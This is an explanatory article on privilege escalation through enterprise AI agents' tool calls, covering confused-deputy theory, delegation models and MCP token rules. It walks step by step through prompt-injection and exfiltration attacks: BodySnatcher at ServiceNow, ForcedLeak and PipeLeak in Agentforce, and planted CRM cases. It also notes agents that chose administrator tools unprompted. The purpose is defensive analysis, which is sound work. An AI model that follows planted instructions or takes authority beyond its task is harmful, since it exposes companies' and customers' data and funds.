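# Privilege escalation and parameter abuse through tool calls in enterprise AI agents

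## What is privilege escalation when the caller is an AI agent?

In computer security, privilege escalation means that a user or program gains access or powers that a system's rules should have withheld. The term comes from systems where an administrator decides beforehand what each account may do, and the system checks every action against that decision. AI agents fit this arrangement only roughly. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as AI models that act on computer systems for a person by calling tools in a loop. The person states a task in ordinary language. The model then calls a piece of software, reads the result, and chooses the next call, repeating this until it finishes the task. Usually nobody has written down which calls a task should involve, and text the model reads along the way can change what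 it does next.

Companies connect such agents to the software that runs the business. An enterprise resource planning (ERP) system stores records of accounts, purchasing and stock, while a customer relationship management (CRM) system stores records of customers and sales. Production systems are the live servers and databases that run a company's products, as opposed to the copies engineers use to test changes.

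### From a request to a changed record

An accounts-payable department pays a company's suppliers, which ERP systems call vendors. Suppose that the department uses an agent with four tools.

| Tool | Parameters | What it does in the ERP system |
|---|---|---|
| `get_invoice` | invoice number | reads an invoice: vendor number, amount, the supplier's free-text remarks |
| `get_vendor` | vendor number | reads a supplier's record, including the bank account on file |
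| `update_vendor_bank` | vendor number, new bank account | replaces the bank account on file |
| `create_payment` | invoice number, vendor number, amount | orders a payment to the bank account on file |

A clerk types a request to pay invoice 4417. The host, which is the software around the model, has already put a description of each tool in the model's input, including its name, purpose and parameters. The model reads these descriptions with the request and produces a tool call, a short piece of structured text containing the tool name `get_invoice` and the invoice number 4417. Nothing has happened in the ERP system yet.

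The host then reads the call, attaches a credential (a password or token that proves which account is calling), and sends a request to the ERP system's application programming interface (API), which other programs use to access the system. The ERP system checks that the account is allowed to read invoices and returns the record. The host adds the record to the model's input, and the loop begins again.

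Vendor 208 sends invoice 4417 for 1,840 euros. Company rules allow payments only to active vendors, so the model calls `get_vendor` for 208, and then `create_payment` with 4417, 208 and 1,840. The ERP system writes a payment record, and the bank later sends the money. `create_payment` has no bank account parameter, so the money goes to whichever account is in the vendor's record at that moment.

Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, describe the same chain and insist on a distinction that is easy to lose in it. When a model decides to call a tool, it has made a proposal. Whether the call may run is a separate decision, and some other part of the system has to make it. They also point out that four different parties may stand behind one call: the user who asked, the model that chose the action, the host that holds the credential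 and the service that receives the request. The ERP system sees an account and a well-formed request. It sees neither the clerk's sentence nor the supplier's remarks that the model read a moment earlier. (Whether the account belongs to the agent or to the clerk varies from company to company.)

### Escalation before agents

In ordinary software, privilege escalation means exceeding what an account is allowed to do. *Testing for Privilege escalation (OTG-AUTHZ-003)*, from an archived web application testing guide by the software security foundation OWASP, defines it as a user getting access to more resources or functions than they are normally allowed, when the application should have prevented it. Vertical escalation gives a user the abilities of a more powerful account, as when a trainee who may only read invoices manages to pay one. In horizontal escalation, a user gets access to what belongs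 to someone with equal privileges, as when an online bank customer reads another customer's statements.

Harm through parameters is much older than language models. In one OWASP test, which closely resembles a tool call, the tester changes the group number and order number in a web request to see whether someone outside the group can open the order. The changed request calls the same function with different values.

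Agents add a go-between, which is also an old problem. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine code, in a directory named SYSX. Engineers gave the compiler permission to write files in that directory so that it could record statistics there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. The compiler also let users name a file for optional debugging output, and one day a user entered the name of the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, and the debugging output overwrote the billing information.

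Every component did what its designers intended. The user had no right to write to the billing file, but the compiler did, and it used that right on the user's behalf. Hardy traces the fault to an authority "stemming from two sources". The user lends the compiler some rights by running it, the licence gives it others, and the compiler cannot specify which to use when it opens a file. Hardy finds problems with the obvious fixes. A ban on output to SYSX would stop people who may legitimately write there, and a ban on output to the billing file would need amending whenever someone added another sensitive file. Tymshare did add a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two.

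Hardy's remedy is the capability, an unforgeable token that both names a file and grants the right to use it. If users must supply such a token instead of just a file name, they can only supply files they are allowed to write to.

The accounts-payable agent is in the same position as the compiler. Its account can pay any vendor and change any bank details, someone else supplies a number, and the ERP system checks the permissions of the agent's account. The agent is worse off in one respect, because the model generates each value from everything in its input, including text the user has never seen. With the compiler, fixed code passed the file name from the user to the operating system, so only the user could choose it.

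Two design principles from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, apply to both cases. Under least privilege, every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. This limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to examine after a misuse. Under complete mediation, the system should check that every access to every object is authorized. It therefore needs a reliable way to identify the source of each request, and its designers should be skeptical of reusing the result of an earlier check.

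Tymshare's operating system did check access when the compiler opened the file. The weaker point was the compiler's licence, which covered a whole directory when the statistics needed only one file. Least privilege limits the damage a confused deputy can do, but it does not prevent the confusion. A narrower licence would have protected the billing file, but Hardy notes that a user could still have named the statistics file and overwritten it.

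### Instructions from people who may not give them

Prompt injection is text that an agent treats as an instruction even though the person who wrote it has no right to instruct the agent. In direct injection, that person types the text into the agent's input, for instance to get the agent to ignore limits the company has set. In indirect injection, the text is in data that the agent reads. For example, anyone who can send the company an invoice can write in its remarks field. If they write an instruction there to change the supplier's bank details before paying, the model may call `update_vendor_bank`. They need no login or permissions in the ERP system to do this.

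Surapani and colleagues classify this as an authorization failure, a variant of the confused deputy in which an agent acts on untrusted content with the authority of the human at the top of the chain. A company that sees injection this way can ask why the agent had that authority, rather than treating injection purely as a weakness of the model and waiting for a better one.

Agents often can't ignore every outside instruction and still be useful. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent asked to summarize an issue on GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The agent finds that the issue depends on a second one and summarizes both, which the user may well welcome. *ToolFence* (2026) gives a harder example, in which a user asks an agent to log in to a website. The site sends a one-time code to the user's mailbox and tells the agent to fetch it and enter it on a confirmation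 page. The login fails unless the agent follows these instructions, which an outsider wrote.

Christodorescu and colleagues would separate the harmful cases from the useful ones by the provenance of the text that prompted the change (the record of where it came from) and by how far the change goes. They compare the problem to loading outside code into a running program. Browser developers have spent years isolating the scripts that web pages load. Agents so far have nothing as dependable, and an agent often can't establish who wrote an instruction.

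### Measuring a call against the task

If the user's request is the legitimate source of authority, escalation can be defined by the request. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, do this formally. Call the user's request *q*, and let *T(q)* be the smallest set of calls that fulfils it. A call *c* consists of an agent, a tool and the parameter values. A round of work starts with the request and ends when the agent makes no further calls. The agent has escalated if, at any step of the round, it makes a call for which

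*c* ∉ *T(q)*

that is, a call outside the smallest set. Messages from one agent to another count as calls too.

For the clerk's request, *T(q)* has three members:

- `get_invoice` with 4417
- `get_vendor` with 208
- `create_payment` with 4417, 208 and 1,840

Any call to `update_vendor_bank` is outside the set, whatever its parameters, because the task never needs that tool. A call to `create_payment` with 4417, 208 and 18,400 uses the right tool but is also outside the set, because a call includes its parameters. Looking up vendor 209 is outside the set too, even though nobody loses money by it, because the definition has no threshold of harm.

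*ToolFence* calls the two main cases cross-tool escalation and within-tool attacks. Cross-tool escalation uses a tool that the task doesn't call for, and a control that takes the task into account can stop it fairly easily. In a within-tool attack, the tool's name stays the same, and this is harder to defend against, according to the paper. In its example, which is close to the clerk's, a user states an amount and asks the agent to pay it to the recipient named in a bill.

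Ji and colleagues show the harder case in a simulated smart home. The owner asks the agent to grant door access to a daughter, whose identification number is in a recent message. The agent runs inside CaMeL, a defence that fixes the order of the calls from the owner's request alone, before the agent reads any message. An attacker has added text to the message that supplies another number. The agent follows the planned order of calls but uses the number the attacker supplied, so the attacker gets door access. The demonstration shows that a correct plan can carry a wrong value, though it does not measure how often such an attack works.

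### Who knows the smallest set?

Ji and colleagues call *T(q)* "oracle-defined". The definition assumes that someone who knows the right answer supplies the set, and they concede that a system often does not know the set in advance.

The clerk's request shows why, because the only number it contains is 4417. The vendor and the amount become known only after `get_invoice` has returned, and they come from a document that an outsider wrote. A list drawn up before the first call would therefore lack both values, and completing it afterwards means taking them from text that an attacker might have written. Even the second call is open to dispute, because `get_vendor` belongs to the smallest set only because of a company rule that the clerk did not mention.

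Christodorescu and colleagues explain the difficulty by comparing agents with phone apps. An app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs, and a reviewer can check the list against the code. An agent works from a user's request, and the next request may need different permissions. If a user asks the agent to comment on GitLab issue 745 that the work is done, the only permissions it needs in the user's account are to open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the permissions have to change, and by now the agent's input contains text from the page. The company could safely clear that input and work out the permissions afresh, but the agent would lose what it had learned.

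Tasks also grow while the agent works on them. *ToolFence* describes a user who wants an agent to answer an email with a file from a cloud drive. The first plan omits a tool that the agent turns out to need, so a system that blocks every tool outside the plan would keep the agent from finishing. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) argues more generally that the authority a task needs can change as new subgoals appear, so an initial estimate can be too narrow or too broad.

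In a test, whoever writes the task can also write down the smallest set, and a tester can then count the calls that fall outside it. Nobody does this in a working accounts department. The definition is useful for judging calls afterwards, but a control that has to decide before a call runs must rely on an estimate of the set.

### Five routes of attack

Ji and colleagues, who also build a defence named SEAgent, identify five routes to privilege escalation by checking whether an attacker could control each kind of message and action in their model of an agent system.

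1. Direct prompt injection: a malicious user puts the instruction in the request.
2. Indirect prompt injection through a tool result, such as the remarks on an invoice.
3. Injection through a retrieval database. Many agents search a store of documents and add the matching passages to the model's input, a technique known as retrieval-augmented generation. An attacker who can plant a passage in the store, say among the department's payment procedures, can reach the agent that way.
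4. Instructions in a message from another agent.
5. Unauthorized tool calls by an unverified agent from a third party.

The paper calls the fourth route the confused deputy attack. In its demonstration, a user installs a search agent that has no tool for opening the front door. Hidden instructions in the search agent make it ask the smart-lock agent to open the door, which the smart-lock agent does. Injected text in a web page can make a non-malicious search agent pass on the same request. Hardy's term is broader than the paper's use of it, and also covers a single agent that changes a bank account because of a remark on an invoice.

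The list assumes that the tools come from a trusted source, that a single agent is itself trustworthy (though third-party agents in a larger system may carry hostile instructions), and that agents escalate only when hostile input prompts them to. The third assumption is the weakest, because *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) records agents that chose an administrator's tool with no attacker present, even though ordinary tools were available.

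### Where the definitions part

The access-control definition counts a call as escalation only if the account isn't allowed to make it, while the definition by Ji and colleagues counts any call that the task does not need. The two often give the same result, but they can differ. Suppose a clerk at a small firm and the agent's account are both allowed to pay invoices and edit supplier records. The clerk asks the agent to pay invoice 4417. The remarks on the invoice give new bank details, and the agent calls `update_vendor_bank` with vendor 208 and the new account, which is escalation only under the second definition.

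The agent's account and the clerk are both allowed to make this call, so it is not an escalation under the access-control definition. The task definition does count it as one, because the clerk asked for a payment and not for a change to the record. This is true even if the remarks are genuine, which they may be, since suppliers do change banks. The ERP system's permission tables aren't enough to identify this kind of escalation, because it depends on what the clerk asked for.

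The definitions can also disagree in the opposite direction. A warehouse employee who is not allowed to see bank details asks the agent which account the company holds for vendor 208. The agent calls `get_vendor` with 208. The request needs this call, so it lies inside *T(q)* and is acceptable under the task definition, but it is escalation when measured against the employee's own rights, as in Hardy's story. A check of the agent's permissions alone would miss it.

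Ji and colleagues use this older sense themselves. In their smart home example, a guest with limited permissions tries to have the front door opened, which is an escalation because the guest lacks the rights to do so. Read literally, their definition would not count it as escalation if the guest simply asked and was let in. Their experiment avoids this problem by combining the guest's words with a request from the owner, so that escalation is measured against the owner's task.

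Neither definition contains the other, so anyone who claims that a control stops privilege escalation needs to specify whether they mean escalation beyond the requester's rights or beyond the task. Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, include both kinds when they describe authority that the user did not grant or the task does not need. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) adds the task test to the rights test: even a perfectly authenticated tool should be unavailable when the user's request does not justify its effect.

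Other writers use the term more broadly. Surapani and colleagues apply it to authority that grows as it passes from the user through one agent to the next, even though each handover should narrow it. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) uses "semantic privilege escalation" for cases where the system has authorized every call but the calls together exceed what anyone meant to allow. A change of bank account followed by a payment can be such a case, and a check that examines one call at a time will miss it. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) applies the term to content that the host presents to the model at a higher level of instruction than its origin warrants, such as a tool's output that later appears as the user's own words.

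## Whose authority does an agent's call carry?

When the accounts-payable agent calls `get_vendor`, the ERP system checks the permissions of the account the host has attached to the call. The company picks that account when it sets up the agent. That choice determines whether the warehouse employee, who is not allowed to see bank details, can get vendor 208's by asking the agent.

| Arrangement | Whose permissions the ERP system checks | What the warehouse employee can reach |
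|---|---|---|
| Shared service account | the agent's account, the same for everyone | anything the agent's tools and account allow, including all bank details |
| Builder's credentials | those of the employee who built the agent | anything the builder may do, as far as the agent's tools extend |
| Rights of the user | the warehouse employee's own | only what the employee could open without the agent |
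| Agent's own identity with delegated user rights | the agent's and the employee's | only what both of them may do |

Companies have long used service accounts, which belong to programs instead of people, for software that runs the same steps on the same records every time. But an agent, as Surapani and colleagues point out, chooses its tools as it goes and reads untrusted text between calls. An account that must cover every request anyone might make tends to have broad permissions, and everyone who can type to the agent gets to use all of them. The host can still check who is typing and turn them away, but the ERP system can't, because every call comes from the same account, whether the request is from the head of finance or the warehouse. If the host logs in with a static API key, a fixed secret that works for whoever holds it, the ERP system also can't distinguish the agent from someone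 who has stolen the key.

The second arrangement often arises because it is convenient. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents, a "maker" who adds a tool can connect it with a personal login, which the agent then uses for everyone. Microsoft warns that an end user might retrieve information or perform actions that only the maker's account permits. Suppose the head of purchasing builds a vendor lookup agent this way and shares it with the warehouse. Warehouse staff can then read bank details without any attack, and the connected service attributes their requests to the head of purchasing.

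Microsoft enables both options, the maker's credentials and the user's, by default. It recommends the maker's for low-risk uses, such as finding the support team's phone number for a postal code, and the user's wherever a company must restrict data to particular people. Administrators can also disable the maker option. Microsoft planned the general release of that control for 25 August 2026, according to a company notice that the website itelio reposted. Disabling it applies at once to every agent in the affected part of the system. Each tool call then needs a signed-in user, so agents that run on a schedule or in the background fail.

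The warehouse employee gains no extra access through an agent that acts with the user's own rights. Copilot Studio asks the user to sign in to the connected service, and the agent can do only what that user is allowed to do. But an administrator who asks for a summary of one support ticket gives the agent every administrator permission for a job that needs very few. An outsider can try to exploit those permissions by planting text where the administrator's agent will read it.

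In the fourth arrangement, the agent has its own identity and also carries evidence of which user it is working for. Surapani and colleagues propose an identity record that names the running agent, the company operating it, the person who authorized it, its tools, what that person delegated, and when the delegation expires. In their design, the agent's login proves only which program is calling. The company issues the authority to act separately, and only after checking the user, the policy and the requested call, so that the login alone doesn't give the agent access to everything.

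### Working out the intersection

A service that knows both the user and the agent needs a rule for combining their rights. If the agent should also stay within its task, the rule has three parts:

*effective rights = user's rights ∩ agent's rights ∩ rights the task needs*

The symbol ∩ means keeping only what all three sets share. Surapani and colleagues give three reasons for such a rule: a user may ask for something the company prohibits, a company may offer tools that a particular user is not entitled to, and no step in a chain should pass on more authority than it received.

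A sales assistant asks an agent to enter a new phone number in customer 3071's CRM record, look up her credit limit and delete an outdated note. The sales assistant has permission to edit contact details and delete notes but not to see credit limits. The agent has permission to read the whole record and edit contact details but not to delete anything.

| Action on record 3071 | User may? | Agent may? | Task needs it? | Result |
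|---|---|---|---|---|
| change the phone number | yes | yes | yes | runs |
| read the credit limit | no | yes | yes | refused |
| delete the old note | yes | no | yes | refused |
| change the email address | yes | yes | no | refused |

A single "no" blocks each of the last three calls. If the agent used a service account with the permissions in the "Agent may?" column, the assistant would learn the credit limit. If the agent used only the assistant's rights, it could delete the note, and it could also change the email address if something in the record misled it.

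The user column addresses escalation beyond the requester's rights, and the task column addresses escalation beyond the task. The task column is harder to fill in. Administrators maintain tables of what users and agents may do, but a system has only an estimate of *T(q)*, the smallest set of calls for the task. Surapani and colleagues find a similar gap in the access controls that Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer for agents in their clouds. These controls can limit the kinds of tool an agent may call, but the agent's credential does not record which task justifies a call, and the service receiving the call gets no information about what the user delegated.

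The table also doesn't determine which phone number the agent writes. It would do so only if the task's entry included the parameter value as well as the action.

### Five layers of principals

A principal is a person or program whose authority a system can represent, limit and audit. Surapani and colleagues arrange the principals behind a tool call in a hierarchy of five layers:

- Layer 0 is the human user, such as the clerk, and is the source of legitimate authority.
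- Layer 1 is the operator, the company that configures the agent, chooses its tools and issues its credentials.
- Layer 2 is the orchestrator, the main agent, which plans the work and decides when to act.
- Layer 3 consists of sub-agents, to which the orchestrator gives parts of the job.
- Layer 4 consists of the tool endpoints, such as the ERP system's API, where calls take effect.

Authority should narrow at each lower layer, so a sub-agent that only has to summarize a document should not inherit the right to change it. The layers show the order of authority, but the route through them can vary because agents can split work among several others and combine the results.

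Information takes a different path from authority, so Surapani and colleagues keep two graphs. The delegation graph shows who passed authority to whom, and the provenance graph shows where text came from and where it went. Layer 4 appears in both because the ERP system carries out the agent's calls and also returns the invoice remarks that an outsider wrote. Before a call runs, a system should use the first graph to confirm that the authority exists and the second to confirm that the text prompting the call was allowed to trigger its use. Most systems have no complete version of either graph. Surapani and colleagues offer the model as a common vocabulary for comparing mechanisms, not as formal semantics.

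Their invoice example shows what happens without them. A user lets an orchestrator summarize the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text asking for a payment. The orchestrator passes this request to a finance sub-agent but leaves out the read-only restriction. The sub-agent's tool has a valid credential, so the payment service accepts the call and makes the payment.

The service has correctly authenticated its caller as a known program, as it would for a payment the user had requested. The credential doesn't show that the user wanted only a summary or that a stranger's message led to the call.

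Adding detail to an ordinary token would not help much. Tokens typically carry scopes, which are named permissions such as `email.send`. That scope permits sending email in general and doesn't specify the task, recipient or content. A token can also remain valid after the task is over. Surapani and colleagues note that even a digital signature proves only that the holder of a key delegated some authority. It doesn't prove that a person understood and intended a particular payment.

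### BodySnatcher

A service that gives an agent the user's rights also has to verify who the user is. ServiceNow, whose platform companies use for IT support and other internal work, got this wrong in 2025.

ServiceNow's older chatbot, Virtual Agent, takes users through fixed workflows called topics, such as resetting a password or filing a ticket. Employees can also reach it from Slack or Microsoft Teams through an API. ServiceNow keeps a provider record for each connection, which specifies how the outside program authenticates and how the system matches an outside person to a ServiceNow account.

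Aaron Costello of AppOmni, which sells security software for business applications, found a six-step attack that let someone with no ServiceNow account become an administrator of a customer's system. He called it BodySnatcher (CVE-2025-12420).

1. ServiceNow had added new providers so that outside agents could communicate with its own. They accepted a fixed secret, which was the same for every customer. Anyone who obtained it could contact any customer's system on which these providers were active, though only as an unidentified outsider.
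2. The providers linked the outsider to an account by email address alone, without a second proof of identity. The attacker supplied an administrator's address, and ServiceNow processed the rest of the conversation as the administrator's.
3. The attacker used the same API to reach an internal topic that starts AI agents, and selected an example agent that ServiceNow shipped to its customers. This agent had a tool that could create records in arbitrary tables.
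4. The attacker told the agent to create a new user and give that user the administrator role.
5. The tool needed confirmation before each of the two changes. The agent's questions went to a preset address that the attacker could not read, so the attacker waited a little and sent the approvals blind.
6. The attacker reset the new user's password through the normal function and logged in as an administrator.

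The first two steps are an authentication flaw that could occur in software with no language model. Costello considered the risk from them alone "relatively minimal", because topics limit Virtual Agent to paths a developer has defined. The most useful attack he found was to message human support staff in someone else's name, and the attacker would not have received their replies.

The agent made the false identity far more useful, because it offered a general tool for writing records where the chatbot had offered fixed workflows. Assigning the role also required the new user's internal number, which the attacker could not see but the agent could. The confirmation step gave no protection, because the impostor was the one approving the changes. Anyone with the right permissions could run the agent outside testing as long as it was active. Costello writes that customers had little reason to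 expect any of this, because the general belief was that an agent first had to be deployed to a suitable channel.

In BodySnatcher, the platform accepted the attacker as the user, and the agent did what that user asked, with no prompt injection involved. The attacker controlled two of the three factors in the intersection rule by impersonating the user and writing the task. Only the agent's own rights could still limit the attack, and the example agent's rights were almost unlimited. If that agent had only been able to create support tickets, an attacker posing as an administrator could have done nothing else with it.

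GCVE's *Unauthenticated Privilege Escalation in ServiceNow AI Platform* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, lists two severity scores out of 10. ServiceNow gave the vulnerability 9.3, and the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 9.8 using an older version of the scale. The entry classifies the weakness as execution with unnecessary privileges, which describes the powerful agent better than it describes the login.

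AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025, and ServiceNow fixed it on 30 October by changing the providers' credentials and removing the example agent. ServiceNow updated the systems it hosts and supplied updates to customers who run their own. The public vulnerability record followed on 12 January 2026. TechRadar's *ServiceNow patches critical security flaw which could allow user impersonation*, reporting on the company's announcement, stated that there was no known exploitation. The US cybersecurity agency CISA also entered "none" under exploitation on 14 January. Someone could still have used the flaw without anyone noticing.

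AppOmni calls BodySnatcher the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found up to then, but the company sells protection for ServiceNow agents, so its ranking deserves some caution. Its warning that customers may still be exposed is easier to accept. The October repair removed one secret and one agent, but a customer's own integrations may still link accounts by email address, and its staff may have built equally powerful agents. AppOmni advises customers to require a second proof of identity when linking accounts, review agents before deployment and switch off unused ones.

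### Tokens that carry the delegation

The main fixes build on OAuth, a standard that lets a program act for a user at another service without the user's password. The user signs in at an authorization server, which issues the program an access token. The token has scopes and usually an audience, which is the service that should accept it.

Token exchange, an extension of OAuth, lets a program trade one token for another to use at the next service. The host could exchange the clerk's token for one that works only at the ERP system and names both the clerk and the agent acting for them. The ERP system could then check the rights of both, rather than only the agent's, as it did under the shared service account.

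Another extension, rich authorization requests, lets an authorization include structured details of a transaction. An agent might be permitted to order one payment of 1,840 euros to vendor 208 for invoice 4417, rather than payments in general. The payment service could then refuse a call for 18,400 euros, even if the tool and account were correct.

Surapani and colleagues consider both extensions partial answers. They found no shared vocabulary for such details, so a service that receives a token from a different system can't always verify that the token grants no more than the previous one. Turning the user's sentence into permissions that the service can evaluate without trusting the model that translated it is harder.

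Some token designs make the narrowing automatic. A macaroon is a token to which its holder can add restrictions, such as a time limit or a single permitted recipient. Biscuit tokens work similarly, and each added block can only reduce what the token permits. An orchestrator could use such a token to give a sub-agent read access to a single inbox. In the invoice example, the sub-agent could not have used that token to pay anyone, even though the orchestrator's instructions omitted the restriction. Such tokens are close to Hardy's capabilities. They work only if the receiving service can interpret the restrictions, and the versions designed for agents are early proposals.

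### The Model Context Protocol's rules

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. An MCP client on the host's side sends calls to an MCP server, which offers the tools. The server often has to call another API to do the work, which raises the question of which token it should use for that call.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), part of the revision of 28 July 2026, requires the client to state which server it wants a token for, and requires that server to reject any token that the authorization server did not issue for it. When the server calls another API, it must use a separate token issued by that API's authorization server and must never forward the one it received. The revision also recommends short-lived tokens, so that a stolen one is useful for less time. In a related change, Model Context Protocol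 (2026) forbids clients to reuse credentials from one authorization server with another.

The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* explains why forwarding tokens, or "token passthrough", is banned. Suppose an MCP server for vendor records accepted any token and forwarded it to the ERP system. A thief with a token from another service could use the server as a go-between, making it another confused deputy. The ERP system might rely on the server to have checked the token, and its log could attribute the call to the wrong party.

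The same guidance describes a confused deputy problem involving user consent. Some MCP servers act as proxies and use one fixed client identity at an outside service, whichever client sent the request. After a user consents once, the outside service may store a cookie in the browser and skip the consent page the next time. An attacker can register a client with the proxy and send the user a link. When the user clicks it, no consent page appears, and the browser delivers an authorization code to the attacker, who exchanges it for a token and gains the user's access. MCP therefore requires such a proxy to get the user's consent for each client before contacting the outside service.

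Servers also must not accept possession of a handle as proof of identity. A handle is an identifier, such as a shopping cart number, that a server issues so that it can continue a piece of work in a later call. Servers should tie each handle to a user and take the user's identity from the verified token, not from anything the client supplies. BodySnatcher worked because ServiceNow's providers accepted an email address supplied by the client as proof of identity.

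These rules apply only where a company uses them, because authorization is still optional in the July revision, according to WorkOS (2026), a company that sells login software. *MCP’s Auth Hardening*, from the security vendor Tigera, adds that the changes strengthen how a client authenticates to a server but leave agent identity, authorization of individual requests, delegation and audit outside the specification. An MCP server can therefore follow every token rule and still use a single service account for the API behind it, which repeats the first arrangement, this time between the server and the API.

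Partway through a long task, an agent may need a permission it did not request at the start. MCP lets the client ask for more permissions at that point, which is known as step-up authorization. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the client should then keep the scopes it requested earlier. This saves the user from approving the same things again, but the agent's authority grows during the task, even if it no longer needs some of the earlier permissions.

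### Proper rights and a misled agent

Suppose a company gets all of this right, and the remarks on invoice 4417 again lead the agent to call `update_vendor_bank`. The host has exchanged the clerk's token for one that names both clerk and agent, and the ERP system checks the rights of both. If both may edit vendor records, the call passes this check, and only the task column of the intersection rule would stop it.

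A company could give the agent fewer tools, or use a rich authorization request that covers only the payment. But the vendor number and amount in that request come from the invoice, and if an attacker has altered the invoice, the authorization server will issue a valid token for the attacker's amount. In AppOmni's earlier attack on ServiceNow, Costello tricked agents into recruiting more powerful ones. Identity checks don't help against that attack either when the system has correctly identified the user behind the first agent.

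## How can text in a business record turn an agent's tools to its author's use?

Invoice remarks are only one place where people with few permissions can write in a company's records. Website visitors fill in contact forms, and employees describe problems in support tickets. Most of them aren't allowed to read anyone else's records, but an agent that mistakes their text for an instruction can bypass that limit for them.

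The attack has two stages, which may be months apart. First, the author submits the text, and the business system stores it as an ordinary record. Later, an employee asks the agent for something routine, such as a summary of the week's new enquiries. The agent fetches the records with the employee's access rights and may follow the planted instructions. AppOmni calls this second-order prompt injection and considers an agent particularly susceptible if its task involves reading a field that someone other than the current user filled in. Most work with tickets, invoices and customer records involves reading such fields.

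The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* describes an example from August 2025. Michael Bargury, a co-founder of the security company Zenity, planted harmless-looking customer cases in a system that used Salesforce Einstein, an AI product that can update contact details. When a sales representative asked for the latest cases, the planted text made Einstein reroute customer contacts through domains that the attacker controlled. An attacker doesn't need to know who will ask or when, because someone in sales is bound to ask about new cases eventually.

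To steal data, an attacker also needs a way to get it out. Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, reports three conditions that Zenity's researchers identified: the agent reads records from untrusted outsiders, it has tools that reach sensitive data, and it shows users links, images or other rich content. Images can leak data because a browser automatically fetches them from whatever address the agent has written. If the agent puts a customer's name in that address, the request sends the name to the server's owner without the user clicking anything. Zenity traces the technique to June 2023, when the researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated it on a Bing agent.

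### ForcedLeak

Salesforce makes CRM software and Agentforce, a platform for building agents. Its customers can use a feature called Web-to-Lead to put a form on their websites and save each submission as a lead, a record of a possible customer. In July 2025, Noma Security, a startup that sells protection for companies' data and AI models, found that an outsider could use this form to extract data from the CRM system. Noma called the attack ForcedLeak.

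*Agentforce Web-to-Lead Vulnerability Exposed* (Martin, 2025) describes how Noma's researchers prepared the attack. They first asked Agentforce general-knowledge questions unrelated to Salesforce data. The agent answered them, which suggested that it would also accept other tasks outside its job. The researchers then compared the form's fields and chose the description field because it accepts enough text for instructions with several steps. Finally, they worked out what an employee would plausibly ask about a new lead, because the attack takes effect only when someone asks the agent about that lead.

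The Hacker News sets out the attack in five steps:

1. The attacker submits the form with instructions in the description field.
2. An employee asks Agentforce to process the lead.
3. The agent follows the employee's request and the text in the field.
4. It queries the CRM system for information about leads.
5. It sends the results to the attacker through a request for an image.

Salesforce's content security policy, a list of addresses from which the browser may load material, should have blocked the last step. But the list still included a Salesforce-related domain whose registration had expired, and anyone could buy it for as little as five dollars. According to Willison's *ForcedLeak*, the researchers registered the domain and showed lead data arriving in their server's logs. The demonstration asked for leads' email addresses.

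Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025, and Salesforce acknowledged the report three days later. On 8 September, Salesforce began to enforce Trusted URLs for its agents. It also took back the expired domain. Noma published its findings on 25 September and rated the flaw's severity 9.4 out of 10. In a statement that Martin quotes, a Salesforce spokesperson confirmed the patches and called prompt injection a complex and evolving area, but didn't say whether anyone had exploited the flaw.

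### What the repair left in place

Salesforce's Trusted URLs feature checks the agent's output. PromptArmor explains that it replaces untrusted web addresses with a fixed placeholder, so the browser never sends the image request that would leak the data. This also removes links to fake login pages.

Salesforce described the control as protection for data "after a successful prompt injection", so the company expected some injections to succeed. The public could still submit instructions through the form, and the agent could still read them as part of its task. Noma had also blamed loose limits on what the agent could query, and a filter on web addresses doesn't tighten those limits. Noma left customers to check incoming text and search their existing leads for suspicious submissions.

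Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the three conditions that make such data theft possible, and argues that removing one of them is the only reliable defence. He rejects defences that merely make an injection unlikely to work, because an attacker will look for the one per cent of cases that get through. The agent's ability to send data out is generally the easiest condition to remove, so it is a good place to start.

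A little arithmetic supports him. Suppose a planted text has a one per cent chance of working each time an agent reads it, and that each reading is independent. The chance of at least one success in *n* readings is then

1 − 0.99*ⁿ*

which comes to about 63 per cent for a hundred readings. An attacker can reach that number by submitting a hundred leads, at almost no cost. (Real readings aren't fully independent, because a model that has ignored a text once may well ignore the same text again, but the attacker can vary the wording.) A closed exit protects the data however the attacker words the text.

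It only protects against that exit, though, and a business agent usually has several because it communicates with people outside the company. In April 2026, the security company Capsule Security showed that an attacker could again use a public lead form to control an Agentforce agent, this time without an image. In this attack, called PipeLeak, the agent retrieved CRM data with a lead-lookup function and emailed it out, according to Claw Times, which draws on reports by VentureBeat and CSO Online. Capsule found no limit on how much data could leave this way.

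Trusted URLs didn't apply to this attack because the data didn't travel in a web address that the agent displayed. Salesforce's fix again limited how data could leave. The company said that it had "remediated the specific scenario described" and that agents' email actions now require a person's confirmation by default.

The problem extends beyond Salesforce. CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) reports that Capsule also got instructions into Microsoft's Copilot Studio through SharePoint forms, which companies use to collect information. Microsoft had already dealt with a related attack, EchoLeak, which the research group Aim Labs published in June 2025. In that attack, the text arrived in an email to a Microsoft 365 Copilot user. Itay Ravia, the head of Aim Labs, described ForcedLeak as a variant of EchoLeak and expected more attacks of this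 kind on agents that retrieve documents to answer questions.

### SalesBleed

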